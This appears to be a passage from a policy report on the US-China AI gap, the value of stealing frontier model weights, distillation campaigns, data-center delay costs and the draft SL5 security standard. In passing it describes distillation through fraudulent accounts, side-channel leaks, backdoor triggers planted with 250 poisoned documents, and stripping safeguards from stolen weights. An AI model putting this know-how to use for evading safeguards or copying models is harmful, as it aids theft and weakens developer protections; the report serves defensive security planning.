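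Kimi K3 is also much closer to the frontier in some skills than in others. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a comparison of web page coding, which led Axios to write in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it had "all but erased" the American lead. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 trailed an OpenAI model that was already seven months old.

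The gap was wide in hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that took full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. McGuire reads these results as a gap of about six months, although the testers gave no figure in months.

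Most published estimates measure how long ago American developers had a model as good as China's best today. The lead that a thief could erase is the time China would need to match today's best American model without stealing it, which has to be forecast. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend until it reached the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. The trend reached that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos came out. Using the steeper trends of two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.AI, shortened the estimate to about 9 months, with a plausible range of roughly 7 to 12.

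Unreleased models make the lead even harder to measure. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos by February 24, six weeks before the partners did. If the two versions were the same, a comparison of release dates understates the American lead by at least six weeks. Chinese developers may also have better models that they haven't released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it would be arrogant to assume otherwise.

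The gap also widens or narrows with each release. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts it at about 26 points on Epoch AI's index in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 9 points that November. Britain's AI Security Institute saw the gap narrow more slowly. It estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reports.

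Newer estimates still disagree. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued after Kimi K3's release that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put Chinese open models four months behind. In late November, however, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to nine months as the United States tightened controls on chip exports and cracked down on copying.

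A reasonable middle estimate is that Chinese models are six months behind American ones and that China would need nine months to match the best American model of the day. The nine-month figure is less certain because it assumes that trends in both countries continue.

### What a few months are worth

A six-month lead means more when models improve quickly. One common measure of a model's ability is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. scaling01 estimates that this length doubles about every four months. At that pace, a model with a six-month lead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long, and one with a nine-month lead can handle tasks 4.8 times as long. If the best American model can handle eight hours of work, a model six months behind it can handle a little under three. thezvi thinks that Kimi K3 is fewer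 months behind than earlier Chinese models were, but that each month now counts for more because of this pace.

By the same arithmetic, three months of progress multiplies task length by about 1.7, so a developer that made no progress for three months would lose a good part of its lead. A late campus rarely stops all progress, though, because the developer can keep working with the chips it already has.

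An average lead can also hide thresholds in what models can do. In the hacking tests, a gap of months separated models that took over their targets about half the time from one that never did. If China stole one of the successful models, it would gain an ability that its own models lacked. In the earlier break-even example, where a quarter of the lead remains after a theft, a six-month lead justifies a delay of about two months and a nine-month lead justifies about three.

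### What a thief could do with stolen weights

A copy of a model's weights is of limited use without the chips to run it. Moonshot gives away the weights of Kimi K3, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and is too large for a desktop computer. McGuire notes that users have to run it on advanced chips in the cloud, almost all of them American designs, and that Moonshot charges more for access than Anthropic and OpenAI do for some versions of their flagship models. Mythos is rumored to be over three times as large. China would need a great many chips to use a stolen model of that size across its whole economy.

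China has too few AI chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a "large and growing deficit in computing power." China's own policy contributes to the shortage. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission on China in April 2026 that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of AI chips (Lohn, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). Yet they had bought none of the chips that Washington cleared for sale in late 2025, apparently because Beijing preferred to build up its own manufacturers even if that meant shortages. Chinese developers also use chips abroad, and the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

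A chip shortage matters much less to an intelligence service, which may need only a few copies of a model. Lohn describes an attacker in China who linked about twenty AI models and used them to break into real networks with ordinary hacking tools. An operation like that needs far less computing power than a service with millions of users. The chip shortage therefore protects the American economic lead better than it protects American networks from a stolen hacking model.

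A thief who steals a model's weights avoids one training run, but training a successor takes more chips. CNAS puts the cost of such runs at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a forecast that it will pass $1 billion by 2027. The stolen model could help by writing practice problems, filtering data and grading the new model's answers, but this work would also use the thief's scarce chips.

The thief also lacks the recipe that produced the weights and the experience of the people who kept a training run going when something broke. Lohn draws a comparison with the machines that print the most advanced chips, which are hard to build even from stolen designs and take decades of experience to keep running. China tries to fill such gaps by recruiting researchers, using both offers and threats.

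Finally, a stolen model loses value as newer models appear. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, then four months after the theft the owner's newest model can handle tasks twice as long as the stolen one can. After about nine months, Chinese developers would probably have reached the stolen model's level on their own. A single theft therefore gains China at most the lead that existed on the day of the theft. A spy with lasting access is far more dangerous, because they can renew that gain by stealing each new model. Protection that fails once but exposes the intruder could still save much of the lead.

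### The race China may be running

Lohn doubts that China is trying to reach the frontier first. In his account, American companies are racing to build the most capable system at any cost, hoping to replace much human labor and have AI improve itself. China wants its models to be widely used, and its developers give away models that are good enough for many purposes. This undercuts American prices and weakens Washington's leverage as the world's supplier. Some large American companies use the Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers and keep their data in-house.

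He also thinks Beijing would hesitate to depend on an American model. The Chinese government blocks American AI services, fears losing foreign technology in a crisis and knows that a developer can hide triggers in a model. Researchers have planted one by adding only 250 documents to the training data. A thief would have trouble ruling out such a trigger in a stolen model.

If Lohn is right, the arguments on both sides of the construction debate are somewhat weaker. China would gain less from stealing a frontier model, and an American delay would matter less because China is not pursuing the same goal. But he thinks China's motives for theft are growing. The best models now give a tactical advantage in hacking, and their developers hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws. China also can't judge Mythos because it has no access to it.

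### How automated research could loosen the limits

Each of these limits would be weaker if the stolen model could do AI research. A stock of chips too small to serve a country's businesses might still run many copies of an automated researcher. The model could also get more work out of each chip by rewriting the low-level code that runs on it, which would reduce the computing time each experiment needs. scaling01 found Kimi K3 level with the best American model at this skill, among others. Better training methods would also reduce the number of chips needed for the next model.

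Know-how would also become easier to steal. Lohn points out that companies are turning their engineers' experience into instructions and records for AI agents, which a spy can copy. Stealing a model that routinely runs experiments would also give the thief some of that experience. A stolen model that can help build its successor does not become outdated in the same way, because the thief can start improving on it immediately.

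The owner, however, would have the same automated researcher, more chips and a head start. Faster research would make the stolen version outdated sooner, unless the thief could keep up. Aschenbrenner's claim that a theft would wipe out the whole lead therefore also requires that research talent matter more than chips for progress. If progress is still limited by experiments that need large numbers of chips, some of the lead survives.

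Observers still disagree about how close runaway AI progress is. Interviewed in September by Lambert (2026) in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI was struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on AI coding tools was doubling every month, but he did not take this as strong evidence of runaway progress within six months. By December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, thought that recent evidence pointed to shorter timelines.

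### The record of theft

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights, though some insiders alleged such thefts. In testimony in April 2026, Lohn listed smuggled chips, recruited researchers and copied outputs, but no stolen weights. Lohn also mentioned that source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had leaked that spring. The code included a routine meant to spoil the training of models built to copy Anthropic's.

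This record is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. A company may miss a theft or choose not to report it, and an intelligence service that held a stolen model would probably use it quietly. The gap between published models suggests only that Chinese companies are not openly selling copies of the best American ones.

### Distillation as the main observed form of copying

The copying that companies and governments have documented is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. CNAS describes four methods: collecting the stronger model's answers as training data, extracting its step-by-step reasoning, having it clean up existing data, and using it to grade the new model's attempts during training. All four use the same connection as paying customers, and much of the computing happens in American data centers.

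In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. One of the companies, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release. In an April memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale copying (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). By June, Anthropic's accusations had grown to about 45 million exchanges by SCSP's count, and Anthropic attributed 28.8 million of them to operators linked to Alibaba.

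In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy and describes how they hide their requests behind resellers and a gray market of relays known as transfer stations. It also says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness." The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them.

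A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with American officials. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. They have a point about distillation, since American companies use it on their own models and it is not illegal in itself. The American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that well-known American developers build products on open Chinese models.

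It is harder to establish how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS bases its argument on the volume of data. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Denain, estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A third of Lambert's total would be 8 to 21 times the size of that dataset, although CNAS concludes that it would be larger by orders of magnitude. SCSP lists only about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, or around 1 percent. If these were of average length, they contained 1.4 billion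 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 dataset. These are only the exchanges that one American company detected, so the true total could be much larger.

The volume of copied answers may be the wrong measure, because a few thousand well-chosen answers to hard problems can be more useful for training than millions of routine ones. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models.

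CNAS concedes that nobody can measure the effect of copying directly. An analyst would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the copied data, but has access to neither the model nor the data. Test scores don't settle the question, because Chinese models do best in coding and science, where answers may be easiest to copy, but which a company short of chips would also choose to work on. CNAS argues that so many competing companies would be unlikely to put this much effort into something that didn't help. That makes some benefit very likely, but it doesn't show that copying is the main cause.

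How much an American delay would shorten the lead depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States, and ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying new American models, it would slow down too, because there would be fewer new models to copy. If half of that progress came from copying, a three-month pause by all American developers would shorten the lead by about a month and a half, rather than three months. A single company that paused alone would get little of this benefit, because its American competitors would keep releasing models for others to copy.

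### Whether copying outputs makes weight protection pointless

Hardening a building does not stop distillation, because the requests and answers travel as ordinary traffic. If China can get what it wants through distillation, months spent on shielding look wasted.

But a distilled model is only a partial copy. McGuire says that distillation lets a company skip part of the training process, but the company must still do the rest. The hacking tests support this. The US agencies accuse Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, yet Kimi K3 still did not take full control in any of the 41 cases. One likely reason is that American developers block many requests for help with hacking, so there are fewer such answers to copy. A thief who has the weights can remove those safeguards and use all of the model's abilities.

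Distillation also requires access to the model, so a rival who wants one that the developer keeps internal has to steal it or wait for its release. Lohn makes this argument about Mythos, which China could not try out. The models most useful for AI research or hacking are the most likely to stay internal for a long time, so securing their weights protects nearly the whole lead they provide. Once a model is on sale, distillation shrinks that lead anyway, and the weights are worth less to a thief. This favors putting the strongest protection around unreleased models first, which may take up a small part of a campus.

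Defenses against distillation don't delay construction, because a developer can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious patterns and hide the model's reasoning without changing the building. The US agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers altered answers without telling them, though The Next Web objects that customers suspected by mistake would have no way to know this was happening. If such measures make outputs harder to copy, rivals will have more reason to try to steal the weights.

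## Financial models of what construction delay costs

A developer deciding whether to harden a campus will consider the financial cost of delay as well as the months of lead lost. The most detailed public estimate of that financial cost comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins et al.), which uses a financial model to explain why companies put data centers in some countries and not others. *The Compute Coalition* does not study security.

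### How the Carnegie model works

Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center with NVIDIA GB200 chips in ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, India, South Korea, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. For each country, they estimate what the owner would spend on chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes, how long the site would take to open, and what it would earn over twelve years.

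In the model, an hour on one chip rents for $10 at first, the chips are busy 70 percent of the time, and the owner replaces them every four years. Rental prices fall as newer chips come out. After the twelfth year, the model adds a resale value of eight times the site's average annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. The discount rate is 6 percent a year above inflation, roughly a large technology company's cost of capital, so a dollar that arrives a year from now counts for about 94 cents. The total, called the site's life-cycle value, is about $10 billion in the United States.

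| Change to a 100-megawatt American site | Loss of life-cycle value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | 877 |
| Opens a year late | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Opens six months late | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Opens three months late | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |

A year's delay costs roughly $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the site's value, more than any other outside factor that Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested. Electricity matters less than people tend to assume because it costs less than 5 percent of the site's revenue. Land and labor also matter less because most of the money goes on chips and servers, which cost about the same everywhere.

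The United States ranks second, behind the Emirates, but the countries are close enough that a one-year delay to American projects alone would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. A security rule that delayed only American campuses by a year could therefore push some construction abroad, perhaps to places where the US government has less say over protection.

### Why opening late costs so much

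Phillips-Robins and colleagues give three reasons, the first of which is that revenue arrives later. A 100-megawatt site takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity, so a three-month delay puts off almost $600 million in sales. The loss in the table is only $178 million because the owner still makes those sales eventually and also pays many of its bills later. By simple arithmetic, delaying a $10 billion project by a year at a 6 percent discount rate lowers its present value by about $570 million, which is nearly the same as the model's answer. The Carnegie figure is therefore mostly the cost of receiving money later. The loss would be larger if customers went to a competitor in the meantime and stayed there.

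Delay also means that money already spent on land and buildings earns nothing until the site opens. Companies that borrow to build, as Oracle has done, pay interest during the delay, and a long one can force them to renegotiate their loans or cause the deal to fail.

Chips are the largest expense but arrive last, so a developer that learns of a delay early enough can often buy them later. One that learns too late may have tens of thousands of chips sitting idle in a finished hall. Epoch AI spreads the price of servers and networks over their working life at about 24 percent a year. A gigawatt campus has $26 billion of this equipment, so three idle months would waste about $1.6 billion. This would add to the loss Carnegie calculates, because its model postpones the chip purchases along with the opening. A three-month delay therefore costs much more if a hall fails its security inspection after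 the chips are installed than if the developer planned for the delay from the start.

The last reason is that having a stronger AI model sooner gives a compounding advantage. The dollar figures don't seem to include this advantage, since the financial model values every chip-hour at the market rate no matter who uses it. For a company in a close race, this effect could be the largest of the three.

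### From 100 megawatts to a gigawatt

Multiplying Carnegie's results by ten gives a loss of about $5.5 billion for each year that a gigawatt campus opens late, or $1.8 billion for three months. This linear extrapolation is this report's own, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the analysis is similar at a gigawatt because most costs scale with computing capacity. Epoch AI, which scaled up an earlier cost model by Amelia Michael from 100 megawatts to a gigawatt, calls the relationship "not totally linear." Substations and grid connections, for instance, come in large increments.

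The three-month figure is also less precise than it looks. Carnegie's model discounts money year by year, so its results jump when a delay pushes the chip purchases into the next calendar year. In the table, four three-month delays would cost $712 million, but a single one-year delay would cost $543 million. Using a quarter of the one-year loss would put the cost of a three-month delay at $1.4 billion per gigawatt instead of $1.8 billion.

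Large campuses also open in stages. If hardening delays only the first hall and the others open on schedule, most of the loss disappears.

The revenue assumption matters more than any of this. In the Carnegie model, a 5 percent increase in revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent, while a one-year delay lowers it by less than that.

### Other estimates

Estimates of what a gigawatt earns differ. SemiAnalysis has put revenue at $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt for a company renting out AI chips, and concluded that opening a 400-megawatt site six months early is worth billions. At that rate, the site would bring in $2 billion to $2.4 billion in those six months. Carnegie's table, scaled up, gives $1.4 billion for the same period.

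Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) takes its range from contracts companies have disclosed. *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), from SynMax, a firm that tracks construction from satellite images, uses a different benchmark for each type of owner. The highest numbers come from *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, an August SemiAnalysis article by Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026). They report that large blocks of computing power available within a few months now rent at a huge premium, because a developer can earn so much more by selling access to its models.

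| Source | Whose revenue | $ billion per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| SynMax | Landlords who rent out space without chips | 2.3 |
| SemiAnalysis | AI cloud companies | 10 to 12 |
| SynMax | Large technology companies | 14 |
| Modo Energy | Cloud companies with disclosed contracts | 9.7 to 25 |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Owner of the model site, when new | Nearly 24 |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | Owners of scarce capacity available soon | Up to 50 |
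| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | OpenAI or Anthropic selling model access | Over 100 |

If a developer could earn $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of chips that rents for $12 billion, a three-month delay would cost it about $22 billion, roughly twelve times the Carnegie extrapolation. That figure is closer to a ceiling than an estimate, because it comes from a simulation in which every chip serves customers who pay by the token. Developers also use their chips for training and for free users. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that free users accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the computing power OpenAI used to run its models in 2025. Still, the premium for capacity available soon suggests that the Carnegie figure is too low for a developer that is short of chips.

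Companies that build data centers for others have less revenue at stake, but delays are still expensive for them. STL Partners' *Preventing multimillion dollar data centre losses through reporting* estimates that each month of delay costs such a company $14.2 million in lost revenue, overruns and contract penalties. A three-month delay cuts the annual return on an example project over ten years from 17.1 to 12.6 percent. A landlord therefore has good reason to resist a tenant's late request for shielded walls, unless the tenant agrees to pay for the delay.

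### Hardening that costs money and hardening that costs time

The earlier illustration used a $1.2 billion hardening premium for a gigawatt campus. Epoch AI spreads building costs over their lifetime at about 13 percent a year, so the premium comes to roughly $160 million a year, or less than 2 percent of the $8.5 billion that such a campus costs to own and run annually. The table adds the extrapolated cost of delay. Its second row covers a builder that spends twice as much and keeps the original opening date, for instance by hiring more crews.

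| Hardened gigawatt campus | Extra construction ($ billion) | Delay ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens on time | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Opens on time at twice the premium | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Opens three months late | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Opens a year late | 1.2 | 5.5 | 6.7 |

The builder could double its security budget to stay on schedule and still come out $600 million ahead of opening three months late. On the higher revenue estimates, it could spend far more. At this scale, the builder can easily afford security measures that don't delay opening, but the same measures can become very expensive if they do. Whether a measure causes a delay depends largely on when the builder plans it, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper.

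Developers already pay more for electricity to open sooner. Modo Energy compares on-site gas power at $125 per megawatt-hour with grid power at $66 and finds that the difference takes only 2 to 6 percent of revenue. For a gigawatt running all year, the difference is about $500 million. A company willing to pay that could afford a $1.2 billion hardening premium, which equals a little over two years of the extra power cost. On-site power can also make up for time lost to hardening. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that American projects with their own turbines open in 18 months, compared with 30 for those that wait for the grid. However, the fastest builders have already used that 12-month saving.

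A three-month delay would not be unusual. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* cites a Financial Times report, based on SynMax data, that major projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their 2026 dates by more than three months. Investors tolerate such delays when power or equipment is late. Hardening done during such a delay would cost little extra.

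Protection that slows the chips could cost more than protection that delays the site's opening. Carnegie's revenue result implies that losing 1 percent of revenue for the life of a site costs the owner about as much as opening three months late. If encryption made the chips 5 percent slower for twelve years, the owner would lose more than it would by opening a year late. But if governments or banks paid enough extra for a protected site to raise its revenue by 1 percent, that would roughly make up for a three-month delay.

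### What a late campus does to a developer's models

A campus that opens three months late sets a developer's research back by less than three months, because the developer still has its other chips. Suppose the new campus would have added a third to the developer's computing power. Until it opens, the developer works with 75 percent of the planned total. If progress is proportional to computing power, the developer loses a quarter of three months, or about three weeks. The loss would be about six weeks if the campus would have doubled its computing power, and about eight days if it would have added a tenth.

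This changes how much construction delay is justified to protect the lead. In the earlier break-even example, protecting a six-month lead over China justified losing about two months of progress. If the late campus would have added a third to the developer's computing power, an eight-month construction delay would lose those two months.

The conversion fails when the developer needs the new campus for a particular job, such as a training run too big for any existing site, because that job is delayed by the full three months. In most other cases, the assumption of proportional progress probably overstates the loss, since a developer will drop its least promising experiments first. It can also keep research going at full strength by serving fewer customers, which reduces its revenue instead of its lead.

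Renting can fill some of the gap. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SynMax describes Google's deal for 110,000 chips at a SpaceX site as a hedge against late construction. Google's price is about $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per chip-hour, somewhat above Carnegie's assumption. But a developer that runs its best model in a less protected rented hall while it waits for its hardened campus exposes the file it is trying to protect. It would do better to move older models and routine customer traffic there.

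### The short earning life of a new model

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues that developers recoup a significant part of a frontier model's enormous training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," he writes in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes. Carnegie's model doesn't capture this effect.

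GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only four months, from August to December 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI took in $6 billion in that time and spent about $4 billion of it on the computing power to run its models. The remaining $2 billion was less than the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. If GPT-5 had come out a month later and competitors had kept to their own dates, OpenAI could have lost about a quarter of that $2 billion. A similar delay would probably cost more now. OpenAI kept about 30 percent of its revenue after computing costs in that period, whereas Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis estimate of more than 85 percent for one Anthropic model in June 2026.

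Ball was writing about delayed releases, though, not construction. The US government was holding up the release of new Anthropic and OpenAI models at the time, and Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, summarizes the essay as a criticism of improvised government approval for each release. When a finished model is held back, its developer has already spent the training money, and the model becomes more dated as it waits. If a campus is late, the developer may not have started training yet, so it can spend the money later and use newer methods. Ball's argument applies best to a campus meant for serving customers, when a new model is ready but the chips to run it are not.

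It also depends on competitors keeping to their schedules. If a rule delayed every American developer equally, each new model might stay at the frontier for just as long.

### What the financial models leave out

All these estimates measure what an owner or developer gains by opening sooner. A country's interest is different, because some of the revenue that one American developer loses when its campus opens late goes to another American developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the balance of construction to shift toward democracies, and say that the AI buildout as a whole does not need to go faster.

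None of the estimates includes a loss from theft either, so a security measure can only appear in them as a cost. Suppose hardening costs a company $3 billion, including the cost of a three-month delay, and lowers the chance of theft from 50 to 10 percent. It pays for itself if a theft would cost the company more than $7.5 billion. If hardening causes no delay, that threshold falls to $3 billion. The company pays for the delay only once, and the building protects each new model it holds, as long as copies elsewhere are equally safe.

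A theft could well cost a company that much if a rival sold cheap copies of its best model, but far less if an intelligence service kept the model for its own use.

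## What state-level protection demands of a building, and when

The financial examples above assumed that hardening would delay a campus by three months. No public estimate exists to replace that assumption, but the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues lists in detail what a builder would have to provide. We can use that list to work out which requirements could delay the opening, which only cost money, which slow research afterwards and which rule out some options entirely.

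The draft builds on a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and states only what SL5 adds. The web edition, which Thiergart and colleagues updated on June 4, 2026, lists 43 controls and is still version 0.1. Its chapter on construction, the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, repeats the March rules. Neither edition gives a cost or a delay for any requirement, so the sorting in this table is a judgment based on how each measure works. The sorting assumes the builder plans for each measure before design begins.

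| Requirement | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Sealed rooms and guarded entrances | Costs money; may delay opening |
| Shielding against leaked signals | Costs money; may delay opening |
| Shielded racks | Costs money; may delay opening if cooling needs a new design |
| Network cut off from the outside | Slows research; rules out serving customers from inside it |
| Weights confined to one facility | Rules out ordinary training across sites |
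| Vetted staff and escorts | Slows research and repairs |
| Screened components | Costs money; delays opening if approved parts are scarce |
| Security features in chips | Delays full protection, but not the opening |

### Walls, shielding and racks

The draft divides a site into Red Zones, where staff may store or process protected models and secrets, and Black Zones, which have no network path to them. Builders must build a Red Zone like a SCIF, the type of room where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Its walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous, soundproofed barrier, normally without windows. Every entrance has two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. If protected material lies outside locked containers, as it does in a hall of running servers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

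Most SCIFs are offices or meeting rooms. A data hall has far more pipes, ducts and cables passing through its walls, and each must be installed without compromising the barrier. A former cyber operative told Harris and Harris that a data center at SL5 would be a "mega-project" and knew of no ultra-secure project of that size. There are no estimates of the delay, probably because nobody is known to have built such a data center.

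The walls and the power supply also have to block leaked signals, because an attacker who records a chip's radio waves or power use may be able to work out the keys that decrypt the weights. At a demonstration, Harris and Harris watched hackers reconstruct a small model's architecture using only its hardware's power consumption. The draft also bans wireless devices from Red Zones.

How much of this a builder needs depends on the threat. Thiergart and colleagues would apply only some of the SCIF rules. A developer worried mainly about stolen weights and keys would choose different rules from one also worried about sabotage or stolen research methods. Soundproofing, for example, protects conversations much more than it protects files. Public evidence doesn't settle whether protecting the weights requires radio shielding. Some experts think leaked signals carry too little data for anyone to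 steal the weights themselves through them. Harris and Harris consider it plausible that some states can do so under certain conditions, but they redacted their reasons.

Inside the shielded hall, the machines that handle protected weights also need shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. At 100 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt of computing equipment fills about 10,000 racks, and each needs coolant, power and data lines through its shield. In *Open Questions*, the SL5 Task Force leaves unsettled whether racks need the full 100 decibels and whether protected machines need their own rack, room or building.

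If the builder includes the shielding in the original design, it may add cost but no delay on a site that is still waiting for power. On a site with power ready, it could delay the opening by an unknown amount.

Approval could also cause delay. A government agency accredits an ordinary SCIF, but the draft lets the company's chief security officer or the site's security manager certify a Red Zone. That spares the company a wait, though the Task Force is unsure how much assurance such a certificate gives. If a later version required government inspection, a hall full of chips might sit idle until the inspectors arrived.

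### A closed network with the weights in one place

The whole SL5 network is cut off from the internet, but it can connect several sites, including a developer's offices, through encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Every room with access to the network has to be a Red Zone, so the SCIF rules apply to some offices as well as data halls.

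Within this network, the draft sets aside more tightly isolated areas, called weight enclaves, for all the machines that train, run or directly examine protected models. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. Even encrypted traffic leaving the Red Zone has to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, which is stricter than the usual SCIF rule.

Each enclave has to fit in "a single physical facility," which may affect how developers build more than any other rule. When two sites train one model together, they repeatedly exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. The hardware that limits outgoing data cannot distinguish such an exchange from a theft, so someone has to carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule, but they suggest a speculative workaround in which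 the sites exchange updates only once a day, by disk.

The rule has little effect on a company whose next training run fits on one site, but a company that hoped to combine several campuses would have to build a larger one instead. If "facility" in the rule means a campus, the halls of a gigawatt site can still train one model together, but if it means a single building, the largest training run is limited to what one hall can hold.

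The rule may not be safe to relax. The Task Force doubts that encryption can protect long-distance links against leading states, even with several encryption devices in a row. Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that states have established attacks that work even on private fiber-optic lines between data centers.

Developers also can't serve customers from inside the closed network. RAND made an exception in its SL5 measures for models in public use, but said that developers would need more research before they could run such models at that level. In 2025, Thiergart called it an open problem whether a model at SL5 could continue answering requests at all. The draft deals with this by focusing on internal use. Its main case is a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose best models earn more by doing research than by serving customers. To offer such a model to the public,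 the developer has to put copies on machines outside the closed network, where SL5 no longer protects the weights. A campus that depends on customer revenue would therefore harden only the part reserved for internal models.

Research inside the closed network would be slower. Besides the ban on interactive coding near the weights, the draft requires that training data, images and software code from outside first go to a physically separate staging area. Automated tools check them there for hidden attacks, and people review whatever the tools flag, so a researcher who needs a new dataset has to wait. Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best available tools would miss attacks by sophisticated adversaries.

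### Staff, components and chips

The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. One of them must continuously supervise anyone else who enters, including a manufacturer's repair technician. RAND adds that security should come before keeping the system running at SL5. For instance, if a serious fault stops production, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the cause.

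These rules could delay an opening if too few people pass the vetting in time. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), a standard government background check can take months or years. Thiergart considers the government process too slow for the industry. The draft therefore relies on private vetting, with a long disclosure form modeled on the government's and interviews for the top two levels. But private investigators can't see government records, and the Task Force doesn't know whether their checks are good enough for SL5. It is also unsure how far privacy laws in California and Illinois let companies monitor staff.

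These requirements may affect only a few people. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on model weights, told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not move a whole company into a SCIF, because most work doesn't require direct access to the weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to limit that access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable. But a large protected hall also needs technicians to maintain its servers and cooling, and they have to enter it even if they never access the weights.

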